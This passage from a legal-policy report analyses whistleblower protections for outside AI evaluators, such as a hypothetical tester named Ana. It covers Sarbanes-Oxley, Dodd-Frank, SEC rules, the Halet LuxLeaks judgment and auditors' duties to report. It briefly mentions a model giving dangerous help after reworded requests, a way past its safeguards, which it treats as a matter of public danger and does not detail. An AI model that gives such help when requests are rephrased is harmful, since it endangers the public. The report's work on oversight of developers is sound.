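Ana should first consult her own lawyer. The immunity covers disclosures for "investigating" a suspected violation, so she can show the lawyer her results before she knows whether the developer has broken the law. In the main version of her case, the lawyer would probably identify the developer's public statement as a breach of SB 53.

She should give the lawyer copies of only what proves the breach:

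- her scores and a few transcripts that show the model's answers with the safeguards on;
- the message with which the nonprofit sent her results to the developer, to prove that the developer had them in time;
- the developer's statement that outside testing found no serious risk.

She should leave out her results from other projects and anything about how the developer trained the model. She should leave the originals at the nonprofit so that nobody can accuse her of keeping its property. If her access to the model has ended, she shouldn't log in again to repeat the test. Pircio escaped the federal hacking claim because he had used access he already had, and even then the claim under Ohio's computer-crime law survived.

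The lawyer can then send the evidence to California's Attorney General with a letter in which he or she names the suspected breach, explains that the disclosure is only to report it, and asks for confidential treatment. The lawyer can hold back the parts of the transcripts that would help someone make a weapon until the office offers a secure way to receive them. Ana shouldn't warn the developer first, because the developer might get an order like the one against Loftus. She also shouldn't send a copy to a journalist or use the results to help a rival developer, since the immunity covers neither.

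If the developer sues her anyway, she can argue first that a failed safeguard isn't a trade secret, and second that she is immune even if it is. Her lawyer's letter would be the best evidence for the second argument. She should put it in her answer to the lawsuit rather than hope the developer attaches it to the complaint.

If Ana were self-employed, she could follow the same steps, but the developer could also sue her under the agreement she signed. If she were instead a federal official, she could argue that the immunity protects her from prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act for a confidential report to the state. But that Act also covers confidential business information that isn't a trade secret, so the Commerce Department's inspector general would still be a safer recipient.

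In the version where the danger breaks no law, Ana could still consult a lawyer under the immunity if she honestly suspected that the developer had broken the law. Once the lawyer told her it had not, she would have no violation to report, and section 1833(b) would not cover a warning to the Attorney General about the danger alone. She would have to argue that her test results were never a trade secret.

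## Securities law: employees of a listed company's contractors

Trade-secret immunity protected Michael Pircio from part of FirstEnergy's lawsuit, but it couldn't get him his job back. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can sometimes do that for people who, like him, work for a private firm and report the listed company it serves. It forbids retaliation against employees who report certain kinds of fraud or a breach of securities rules. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The section already applied to Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which have been listed for years. It now also applies to Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

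### The fund managers' employees

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for the Department of Labor. The section, as reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, bars a listed company and any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent of such company" from dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise discriminating against "an employee" for a protected report, but Congress didn't specify whose employee it meant.

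The Supreme Court decided whether section 806 protects contractors' staff in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds counted as public companies but had no employees. Lawson, a senior finance director, warned that her employer's accounting overstated the cost of running the funds, which could have raised the fees investors paid. She alleged that her employer then treated her so badly that she had to leave. Zang alleged that his employer dismissed him for pointing out errors in a draft document for the SEC. The companies argued that section 806 protected only the public company's own staff.

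The court ruled for Lawson and Zang by six votes to three. Justice Ginsburg's opinion first reasoned that a rule that no contractor may discharge an employee ordinarily refers to the contractor's own employee. The law's remedies supported this reading, since a contractor could hardly reinstate someone at another company. The companies suggested that Congress had only wanted to stop listed companies from hiring outsiders to fire their employees. Ginsburg saw no sign that this was a real problem, and noted that the listed company would be liable anyway for ordering the firing.

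She also relied on the Enron scandal, in which outside professionals had seen the fraud and suffered for objecting. Enron's executives complained to the brokerage firm UBS PaineWebber about a broker who had advised some Enron employees to sell their shares, and the firm dismissed him within hours. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, took a partner off the account after Enron objected to his questions. Ana similarly fears that her nonprofit will punish her to keep a client happy.

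Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, thought the ruling would cover far too many people. Under it, she argued, a babysitter could sue a parent who worked at Walmart for dismissing him after he reported that the family's teenage son might have committed internet fraud. A cleaning company with a contract at a Starbucks could face a federal case over a false invoice from another client. Ginsburg accepted that the wording covered the household staff of a listed company's employees, but doubted that they would sue. The Department of Labor had applied the section to contractors' employees for almost a decade, and nobody had identified any such employee who had sued over something unrelated to shareholder fraud.

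The court mentioned two possible limits but adopted neither. "Contractor" might mean only a business whose work for the listed company lasts a significant time, and the employee's report might have to concern that work. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result, objected that the second limit had no basis in the statute.

### Is an unpaid tester a contractor?

Lower courts and the Department of Labor have since used versions of both limits. In a 2019 case, the department's Administrative Review Board considered a claim by an employee dismissed by a group of private companies that sold and rented textbooks. The companies sold through a listed retailer and had accounts and a line of credit with a listed bank, according to the National Law Review's *ARB Affirms Dismissal of SOX Whistleblower Claim Against Non-Public Companies* (2019). The board held that these contracts didn't make the companies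 contractors under section 806, so the employee had no claim.

Ana's nonprofit has a better claim to be a contractor, because it signed an agreement with the developer and does skilled work on the developer's product. Section 806 doesn't require payment. But a judge could easily decide that an organisation that tests a model for four days, for free and for its own purposes, isn't working for the developer. METR would have a stronger case, because it spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Congress modelled section 806 on an aviation safety law that defines a contractor as a company that "performs safety-sensitive functions by contract" for an airline. That definition would suit AI evaluators quite well, but Congress didn't copy it.

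Other courts have looked at who committed the fraud. Leo Gibney worked for a market research company and reported that it was overbilling its client, the listed drug maker Merck. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research, LLC* (2014), a judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania called the issue a "close question" but dismissed the case because Merck was the victim of the alleged fraud and hadn't deceived its own shareholders. A judge in New York reached a similar result in *Anthony v. Northwestern Mutual* (2015), where an employee had reported her own firm's unregistered sales staff. Zuckerman Law's *SOX Protection for Contractors Limited to Disclosures About Wrongdoing at Publicly-Traded Companies*, written by lawyers who represent whistleblowers, criticises both decisions, pointing out that a contractor's fraud can cost a listed company's shareholders as much as fraud by the company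 itself.

These decisions do Ana little harm, because she would be reporting the developer's deception, which she discovered by testing its model. They would hurt an evaluator who found that their own organisation had invented test results without the developer's knowledge. But Ana could have trouble with the judge's statement in *Anthony* that section 806 covers a contractor's employee only when that person is "functionally acting as an employee of a public company". An independent evaluator would not want to describe their work that way, for the same reason that joint employment is an awkward argument in California.

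### When the developer ends the contract

*Lawson* stops a contractor from punishing its own staff for whistleblowing, but it doesn't clearly stop the listed company from punishing the contractor. The main appeals court decision suggests that the company is free to do so.

Robert Moody owned an insurance agency that sold policies for American National, a listed insurer. He accused the insurer's officers and directors of breaking SEC rules, and the insurer cancelled the agency's contract. In *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2021), the Fifth Circuit held that section 806 protects employees only from retaliation by their own employer. Moody's employer was his agency, so he had no claim. The court didn't publish the opinion as precedent, so other judges needn't follow it, but it fits the reasoning in *Lawson*. A developer that refuses to share its next model with Ana's nonprofit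 would be in much the same position as the insurer.

In *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2020), the trial judge in the Southern District of Texas had also held that Moody was a contractor, not an employee. A self-employed tester would face the same objection. New York's general whistleblower law allows an individual contractor to sue the developer, but under section 806 she would probably have to prove that she was really its employee.

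Ana would have a better argument if the developer demanded her dismissal by name, because that would harm her job directly. American National had only cancelled a contract between businesses. The Department of Labor's regulations define an employee to include someone "whose employment could be affected by a company or company representative", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOL Decision Supports Expansion of SOX Whistleblower Protections to Contractors*. A developer that can get Ana dismissed can affect her employment. But in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so courts may give the regulation little weight.

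The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also made it a crime for anyone, not just an employer, to harm a person in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. The crime, in section 1513(e) of title 18, covers interfering with the person's livelihood and carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. If Ana told the FBI about a securities fraud and the developer cut off her nonprofit to punish her, prosecutors could in principle charge the developer. They have rarely used the section, however, and Ana couldn't make them use it.

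### From a dangerous model to a misleading statement

Section 806 protects Ana only if she reasonably believes that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law on shareholder fraud. A warning that a model is dangerous doesn't qualify on its own. She must also make the report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or someone at her own employer with authority to investigate. Her letter to California's Attorney General wouldn't qualify, because state officials aren't on the list. A complaint to the developer's safety team wouldn't qualify either, unless someone there supervised her. Reports to the press are also unprotected. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect two of Boeing's internal auditors who had talked to a newspaper.

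She would therefore have to present her finding as evidence of fraud. In the main version of the example, the developer told the public that outside testing had found no serious risk, although it already had her results. If the developer is listed, investors may have bought its shares partly because of that statement. SEC Rule 10b-5 forbids companies from misleading investors about anything important in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, and it isn't limited to financial documents.

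The SEC has punished a company for misleading statements about safety before. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million over its assurances about the 737 MAX airliner. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing said in a press release that the plane was safe, although an internal review had already found a safety problem with its flight-control software. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

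A protected report can also concern test results. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), two employees of a listed company that ran drug trials alleged that colleagues had falsified trial data. The Administrative Review Board let their case proceed. It held that employees needn't prove an actual fraud or show every element of one, and that a report of mail or wire fraud needn't involve shareholders. On that view, Ana could be protected for reporting that the developer was lying about its safety tests to sell subscriptions online. A court that followed *Gibney* or *Anthony* might still require her to report fraud against shareholders, because she works for a contractor.

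Ana may find it hardest to show that investors would care. A false statement breaks Rule 10b-5 only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Boeing's problem had helped cause a crash that killed 189 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane after the second crash. Ana, however, has found a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited. At Microsoft or Alphabet, which earn most of their money from other products, one model's safeguards might not visibly affect the share price. Ana would have a stronger case against a company that depends on a few models and promotes itself as careful, because customers and regulators might react strongly if they learned it had concealed a failed test.

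Vague statements are another obstacle. In a public description of its risk assessments, Anthropic lists testing by outside "red teams" among the techniques it "may employ". A company that says it may use outside testers hasn't promised to use them or said what they found. Ana needs a specific claim that her results contradict, such as a sentence about the outcome of outside testing in the developer's prospectus, its quarterly reports or the document it published with the model.

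In the lawful-danger version, the developer states only that outsiders tested the model, which is true. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but a half-truth can. Ana could argue that mentioning the tests without the result is a half-truth, because investors would assume that the model had passed. If she is right, a listed developer has broken the law after all. If the developer never mentioned outside testing, she has very little to report under section 806, however dangerous the model is.

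### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. Rule 10b-5 already applied to the company, because it also covers private share sales. In November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the public offering, according to the Associated Press. Section 806 has applied since the listing. It gives an employee of an evaluation organisation a claim against that organisation if it dismisses them for reporting Anthropic to a federal agency.

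A registration statement is also easier to challenge than a press release. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue the company over an important false statement in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. An evaluator who finds such a statement about safety testing therefore has less to prove than one who must show deliberate fraud.

Section 806 can cover a developer that has not listed its own shares. It applies to subsidiaries, such as Google DeepMind, whose finances appear in a listed parent's accounts. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as the owner of xAI, so the same rule would apply to xAI if SpaceX were listed.

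If Ana's nonprofit dismissed her, she would have 180 days to complain to OSHA. If the Department of Labor hadn't made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The standards of proof are the same as under California's SB 53, so she would only have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee needn't prove that the employer meant to retaliate. That helps Ana, because her nonprofit might dismiss her without ill will, just to keep its access to models. If she won, she could get her job back, with lost pay, interest and legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force her into private arbitration.

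### The rule against blocking reports to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, "including enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". The rule exempts some agreements that protect communications between lawyers and clients.

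The rule applies to any "person", so it covers private companies as well as listed ones, and it protects any individual, whoever employs them. In *SEC v. Collector's Coffee* (2021), a company had used a settlement to stop investors from talking to regulators. A federal court in New York rejected the company's argument that the SEC had no power to protect people who weren't the company's employees. The SEC has also collected penalties over agreements with customers.

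| Company | Year | Who signed the agreements | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, a listed engineering company | 2015 | Employees whom it interviewed in internal investigations | $130,000 |
| Monolith Resources, a private energy company | 2023 | Departing employees | $225,000 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, a broker | 2024 | Customers who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 | $18 million |
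| Nationwide Planning Associates, a broker, and two affiliates | 2024 | Customers who received compensation | $240,000 |

KBR warned employees that they might lose their jobs if they discussed an interview without approval from its lawyers. The SEC penalised the company even though it knew of no case in which the warning had stopped anyone from reporting. The SEC can therefore act against a developer's contract even if no evaluator has been sued or threatened.

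The J.P. Morgan case is the closest to an evaluator's position. J.P. Morgan's customers could answer questions from the SEC, but their agreements didn't let them contact it on their own initiative. OpenAI's published terms for testers likewise let a tester answer a legal demand but not volunteer a report. Unless the full contracts contain an exception, the SEC could treat such terms as a breach of the rule.

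The rule protects individuals, so it doesn't give the nonprofit a right to report in its own name. It does protect Ana, even though the developer's agreement requires the nonprofit to keep its staff quiet. She could send her results to the SEC, and neither the developer nor her employer could lawfully use the agreement to stop her. If the results contained trade secrets, the trade-secret immunity would protect her.

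Rule 21F-17 covers only communications with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. It wouldn't help an evaluator who wanted to write to the AI Office in Brussels, or to tell the SEC about a danger unrelated to investors. She also couldn't sue under the rule, because only the SEC enforces it. If the developer sued her for breach of confidence, she could cite the rule as evidence that public policy supported her disclosure, and a judge would probably take that argument seriously.

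### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to apply this rule to OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that their letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people. They complained that the company's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed its consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any whistleblower award. Their lawyers argued that the agreements might also break the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the trade-secret law, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. OpenAI said it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements.

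Senator Grassley, a Republican who has worked on whistleblower laws for decades, asked OpenAI for its revised agreements, the number of employees who had asked for permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and the number of SEC investigations the company had faced (Grassley, 2024). He set a deadline of 15 August 2024.

No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. That doesn't mean the SEC found them lawful, since it usually keeps its investigations confidential and often closes them without an announcement. The complaint was about employees, and outside testers sign different contracts. OpenAI published excerpts from those contracts more than a year later.

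### Reporting to the SEC first

The Dodd-Frank Act also bans retaliation, and it can cover Ana when section 806 doesn't. It applies to any employer, so it doesn't matter whether her nonprofit counts as a contractor or whether the developer is listed. If she reported possible securities fraud at a private developer to the SEC, her nonprofit couldn't lawfully dismiss her for it. She could go straight to court, would have years instead of 180 days to do so, and could recover double her lost pay.

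But Dodd-Frank protects Ana only if she reports to the SEC before the retaliation happens. Khaled Asadi complained only to his managers at GE Energy, and the company dismissed him. The Fifth Circuit held that he wasn't a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank because he hadn't reported to the SEC, as Crowell & Moring's *Fifth Circuit Limits Scope of Who Qualifies to Bring Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Retaliation* explains. The Supreme Court adopted the same rule nationwide in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). The SEC's rules now also require the report to be in writing. If Ana tells her director first, section 806 could protect her, but only if the developer is listed. If it isn't, she would be safer writing to the SEC before she says anything at work.

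Dodd-Frank prohibits retaliation only by an "employer", so it does no more than section 806 to stop the developer from withdrawing its models.

### Awards, and why auditors seldom get them

A person whose report to the SEC leads to penalties of more than $1 million can also receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. For a penalty the size of J.P. Morgan's, that would be between $1.8 million and $5.4 million. The whistleblower doesn't have to be an employee, so a self-employed tester or an unpaid specialist can apply, and anyone with a lawyer can stay anonymous until the SEC is ready to pay. The money could make up for a lost career if the few companies in the field no longer want to work with the whistleblower. Only individuals can receive an award, so the nonprofit couldn't claim one to compensate for lost access.

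An evaluator might have mixed feelings about applying, because the developer would point out that the evaluator stood to earn millions from a bad result.

The SEC limits awards for people whose job was to find the problem. Someone who learns of a breach during an audit required by securities law usually can't get one, partly because auditors have their own duty to report. The limits also cover employees of firms that a company has retained to do compliance work or internal audits, or to investigate possible breaches of law. They would probably apply to the AI auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, since those auditors will check whether developers comply with a statute. Ana could argue that she tests models for danger and that nobody retained her nonprofit to check compliance. The developer could answer that her tests were part of the risk assessments California requires.

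People who do compliance work can still qualify in three situations:

- they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors;
- they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation;
- 120 days have passed since they told the company's audit committee, its chief legal or compliance officer, or their own supervisor.

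An evaluator who gave the developer a written report of a failed test could count the 120 days from the date of that report, if the report went to one of those people and described the suspected breach. The restriction affects only the award, so an AI auditor who writes to the SEC on the first day is still protected against dismissal.

Officials at the UK AI Security Institute can't receive an award for what they learn there, because the SEC excludes employees of foreign governments.

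## Financial auditors: the LuxLeaks judgment and the duty to report

The SEC seldom pays whistleblower awards to financial auditors, partly because the law already requires them to report some of what they find. Auditing is the established profession closest to AI evaluation, since an auditor works for a separate firm, sees a company's private records and owes that company confidentiality. However, companies pay their auditors, and listed companies must have one, whereas AI developers can usually choose whether to give evaluators access.

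European judges have had to decide whether a state may punish someone at an audit firm who breaks this secrecy to inform the public. Legislators in the EU and the United States have also required audit firms to report certain findings to the authorities.

### Raphaël Halet's sixteen documents

Halet worked in Luxembourg for PwC, which prepared tax returns for multinational companies and obtained advance agreements from the tax authorities on how the law would apply to those companies. According to the Luxembourg government, he collected, scanned and sent out tax returns. He wasn't an auditor, but Luxembourg's law on auditors' professional secrecy covers everyone an audit firm employs, so he could commit a crime by disclosing a client's papers.

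In October 2010 a PwC auditor who was about to leave the firm copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents, which he later gave to a journalist. A television programme based on them aired in May 2012. Halet then offered the journalist more documents and handed over 14 tax returns and two covering letters between October and December. A consortium of investigative journalists published both men's documents online in November 2014, and the affair became known as LuxLeaks.

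PwC traced the second leak to Halet and dismissed him. In a settlement, PwC limited its claim to a symbolic one euro, but Halet had to let it register a €10 million mortgage on his assets. In 2016 a criminal court convicted him of theft and breach of professional secrecy, among other offences, and gave him a nine-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,000 fine. The Court of Appeal removed the prison sentence but kept the fine. Luxembourg's courts eventually accepted the auditor's whistleblower defence for the documents he had given the journalist. They refused Halet the same defence because, in their view, his documents contained nothing essential or new.

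In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2021), a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed with the Luxembourg courts. The court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges reheard the case and held by 12 votes to 5, in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), that Halet's conviction violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Luxembourg had to pay him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 for his costs.

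### How the court weighed the leak

The court used six criteria from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a case about a civil servant. These criteria would also apply to Ana if she worked in Europe and gave her test results to a newspaper.

| Criterion | Halet | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Other channels | The tax practices were lawful and part of PwC's normal business, so complaining to managers would have been pointless | Harder, because an authority might act on her report |
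| Public interest | Strong, because the returns added to a debate about how multinationals avoid tax | Probably stronger, because the model could help someone kill people |
| Authenticity | Nobody disputed the documents | Strong, because she has her own test records |
| Harm | Damage to PwC, its clients and professional secrecy, as well as the theft itself | Damage to the nonprofit and the developer, and danger to the public if she reveals how to get past the safeguards |
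| Good faith | He wanted neither profit nor revenge | The same, unless she has a grudge or something to gain |
| Severity of the sanction | A criminal conviction on top of his dismissal was too much, even with a small fine | Depends on what happens to her |

The Luxembourg judges had weighed only the harm to PwC. The Grand Chamber decided that a court must consider all the harmful effects of a disclosure, including harm to third parties. It accepted that the leak had hurt PwC's reputation, since clients might doubt that the firm could keep their secrets, but it saw no sign of lasting damage. After a difficult year, PwC's turnover and workforce had grown. The leak could also have harmed the clients whose returns became public. The Grand Chamber also considered the public's interest in punishing theft and in being able to trust professionals with secrets.

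The court still found that the public interest in the documents outweighed all of this. Ordinary taxpayers could understand a tax return far more easily than a complex agreement with the tax authorities, and these returns showed how much profit some well-known companies had declared. The debate had already begun, but the court didn't count this against the disclosure, because people sometimes have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts.

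The court also ranked the kinds of information a whistleblower may disclose. Information about unlawful conduct usually carries the most weight, followed by conduct that is lawful but "reprehensible". Information that only prompts controversy over whether something harms the public interest carries the least.

Four of the dissenting judges thought this last category was so vague that almost anything could fall into it, including a leader's health or a politician's bank balance. They feared it would undermine professional secrecy, and thought it unnecessary because Halet had exposed reprehensible conduct anyway. They also thought it unfair to find against Luxembourg, whose judges had carefully applied the criteria as they stood at the time. The fifth dissenter, Judge Kjølbro, objected separately to the new category.

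### What the judgment settles for evaluators

After *Halet*, a person who leaks a client's secrets can be protected even without showing that anyone broke the law. This could help Ana in the version of her case where the model is dangerous but lawful, because the EU's whistleblower directive covers only breaches and so doesn't protect her there. She could argue that selling a model with such weak safeguards is at least reprehensible. The developer would be in the position of PwC's clients, so a court would have to consider its interests as well as the nonprofit's.

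The court also held that a person's actual working relationship matters more than their legal status, so a self-employed tester could qualify. An unpaid specialist might find it harder to qualify, because the court justified the special protection partly by the worker's economic dependence on the organisation that could retaliate. A professor who spends two days on an expert panel doesn't depend on the developer for a living.

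It's less clear when an evaluator may go directly to the press. The court accepted that Halet had no other realistic way to raise the alarm. Hiding dangerous test results isn't part of the normal work of Ana's nonprofit, and in the main version the developer has broken a law that an authority can enforce. A judge could reasonably expect her to try that authority first. If the danger broke no law and no authority had power to act on it, she would have a better case for telling a newspaper.

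Ana also couldn't predict how a court would balance the six criteria. In Halet's case, two panels of the same court reached opposite results on the same facts, and he won more than ten years after his leak.

The Convention binds states, so Ana couldn't sue the developer under it. She could rely on it if a prosecutor charged her, or if a national court upheld her dismissal or ordered her to pay damages. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a nurse whose employer had dismissed her after she reported staff shortages at a care home. But the Convention wouldn't require a developer to share its next model with anyone. Halet's dismissal stood, and the court treated it only as one reason why also convicting him was disproportionate.

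The judgment also matters in the United Kingdom, which is still a party to the Convention and whose courts must take such rulings into account. It has no force in the United States.

The nonprofit would find it harder than Ana to use the judgment, because the court developed its criteria for workers. In 2019 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation that drew up the Convention, called for a definition of whistleblowers that includes "any individual or legal entity", but the Assembly's resolutions aren't binding.

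### The European duty to report

An auditor with a duty to report doesn't have to persuade a judge that the public interest justified the disclosure. Article 12 of the European Union's Regulation 537/2014 imposes such a duty on firms that audit "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The duty arises when the auditor learns something during the audit that may lead to any of the following:

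- a material breach of the rules on the company's authorisation or of rules that specifically govern its business;
- a material threat to the company's ability to keep operating, or a material doubt about it;
- a refusal by the auditor to give an opinion on the accounts, or an adverse or qualified opinion.

The auditor must promptly tell the authority that supervises the company, or the authority that supervises auditors if the member state prefers. The same duty applies to what the auditor learns while auditing another business with close links to the company. Article 12 doesn't require the auditor to warn the company first, but under Article 7, which covers suspected fraud and other irregularities, the auditor first invites the company to investigate and informs the authorities if the company doesn't.

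A report made in good faith under Article 12 "shall not constitute a breach of any contractual or legal restriction" on disclosure. This protects the audit firm as well as the individual auditor, while the American trade-secret immunity probably protects only individuals.

The regulation also makes it harder for a company to escape scrutiny by changing auditors. The old firm must give the new one access to whatever it told the authorities under Article 12. If the company dismisses its auditor during an engagement, the authorities must receive an adequate explanation.

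### The American duty, step by step

Section 10A of the U.S. Securities Exchange Act gives a company more chances to act before its auditor contacts the SEC. It covers listed companies and those that have filed to sell shares to the public.

1. The audit firm finds information that the company has, or may have, broken any law. It must decide whether a breach is likely and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
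2. Unless the breach is clearly inconsequential, the firm tells management and makes sure that the audit committee knows. This is the group of directors who oversee the audit.
3. The firm reports to the whole board if it concludes that the breach materially affects the accounts, that the company hasn't taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure will probably force the firm to resign or to depart from its standard audit report.
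4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the firm a copy of the notice.
5. If the firm receives no copy, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign instead of continuing the audit, but it must still send the report.

The firm is not liable in private lawsuits for "any finding, conclusion, or statement" in the report it sends under the final step. The SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one.

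Section 10A might already affect a listed AI developer. If its financial auditor came across Ana's results and realised that the developer had lied about them, the auditor would have found an illegal act, because the lie breaks California's SB 53. But the maximum penalty of $1 million would hardly affect a large developer's accounts. Unless the auditor also expected expensive lawsuits or a large loss of customers, it would only have to tell the audit committee.

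An auditor that wants to keep its client can also avoid the later steps by concluding that the breach isn't material or that the company's response is good enough. The European duty also depends on the auditor's judgement, but the company doesn't get the same chance to persuade the auditor that the matter is resolved.

### The rules for nuclear contractors

American nuclear law, by contrast, protects workers who report but does not make reporting an auditor's duty. Under *10 C.F.R. § 19.20*, as amended in March 2026, companies with a nuclear licence and their contractors and subcontractors may not discriminate against an employee for protected activities. In a 1986 letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that this protection covers workers who report safety problems only to their employer. Under its own 2007 rule, the Commission could also fine contractors and subcontractors of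 a company that enriched uranium.

The Code of Federal Regulations also bars any agreement on the terms of employment from containing a provision that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity. If AI law had a similar rule, Ana's employment contract couldn't stop her from reporting. The nonprofit's contract with the developer might still restrict the nonprofit, because it isn't an agreement about employment.

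One nuclear case closely resembles an evaluator's situation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had hired an outside firm to investigate workers' safety concerns at a nuclear plant. In *Hill v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1991), the Secretary of Labor let employees of the firm pursue a retaliation claim against the power company, although it wasn't their direct employer. The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *Moody*, where an insurer had cancelled its contract with an agency.

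The nuclear regulator has a particularly strong means of enforcement, because it can suspend or revoke the licence of a company that retaliates. An AI developer in the United States doesn't need a licence to build or sell a model.

### If Ana's nonprofit had a duty to report

Suppose California imposed a European-style duty on evaluation organisations to tell the Attorney General when a developer misrepresents their results. The nonprofit would compare the developer's public report with Ana's results, see that the report was false, and write to the Attorney General at once.

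An American-style duty would take longer. The nonprofit would first ask the developer's managers to correct the statement. If they hadn't within a reasonable time, it might report to the board on a Monday. The developer would have until Tuesday to notify the Attorney General. If the nonprofit received no copy of the notice by then, it would have to send its own report on Wednesday.

In both cases OpenAI's published terms would allow the report, because the law would require it. The nonprofit would also no longer have to decide whether to risk its good relations with the industry. Other developers would have less reason to avoid the nonprofit, since any competing organisation would have had to make the same report.

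A legal duty to report would give Ana some protection even if the nonprofit ignored it. New York's general whistleblower law doesn't currently protect her, because the breach is the developer's, not the nonprofit's. If the nonprofit were legally required to report the false statement and didn't, she could report the nonprofit's own breach. Firing her to keep her silent would then be much more likely to break the law.

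If Ana were self-employed, she would owe the duty herself and would need the same protection from lawsuits as an audit firm. If she worked for a government institute, the duty could require her managers to pass her results to whoever enforces the law. In the lawful-danger version, a duty modelled on section 10A wouldn't help, because that duty depends on an illegal act. The European duty is a better model because it also covers threats to a company's survival, which needn't involve a breach. A law on AI could similarly require a report when an evaluator finds a danger of mass casualties.

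Neither kind of duty would protect the nonprofit's access to models unless legislators also banned retaliation against the organisation.

### What exactly would evaluators have to report?

Financial auditors have had decades to develop a shared idea of what counts as material. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for the job, and no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new assessment. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree about whether Ana's results showed a reportable danger. One might consider it decisive that the model gave dangerous help after a few reworded requests, while the other might first want to know whether the same advice was in a textbook.

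If organisations faced penalties for failing to report, they might send the authorities every doubtful result, and officials could miss the serious ones. Organisations might also refuse to evaluate the riskiest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors could refuse even without such penalties, because a lawsuit over a damaging report could cost them far more than they earn from the work. Limiting private lawsuits, as section 10A does, would reduce that risk.

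The lack of standards is a strong objection to a broad duty to report "dangerous" models, but a much weaker one to a duty to report false statements about an evaluator's own work. Ana doesn't need an agreed definition of serious risk to see that a developer has changed her score or denied that she found a way past the safeguards. A vague claim such as "no serious risk" would still require some judgement, but the evaluator could compare it with its own written conclusion.

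Legislators could also require evaluators to send every full report to an authority, so that evaluators wouldn't have to decide what to report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving complete reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and giving the public a summary. A developer then couldn't treat sending a report as an accusation. The authority would need secure systems and enough experts to read the reports, and few governments have many people who could judge a test like Ana's.

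### Would developers stop letting evaluators in?

A listed company can't avoid its auditors' duty to report by refusing an audit, but most AI developers could avoid an evaluator's duty by cancelling the tests. They could also give evaluators less information, or hire organisations in countries without such a duty. No country has imposed a general duty of this kind on AI evaluators, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would react.

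The danger is greatest for information that developers now share voluntarily, such as the internal incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI disclosed to METR. If METR had been required to report every such incident to the government, OpenAI might have told it less, and METR's assessment would have been worse. A staged duty like section 10A's would limit this effect, because a developer that dealt with a problem promptly could keep the matter between itself and the evaluator. But it would also give a dishonest developer time to prepare its defence.

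Refusing outside tests would also have drawbacks for developers, since customers, insurers and investors might ask why they had stopped. For large developers, California's disclosure rules would make a sudden end to testing visible. A developer that expected a very bad result might still refuse.

Relying on developers to warn the authorities themselves would be unwise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the chip company NVIDIA had committed to notifying other developers, but not governments, of severe risks.

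The case for a duty to report is therefore strongest where the law already requires an audit, as Illinois will from 2028, because a developer there couldn't avoid the duty by refusing to hire an auditor. The duty could begin with false statements and unlawful redactions, which are easier to identify than dangerous abilities.

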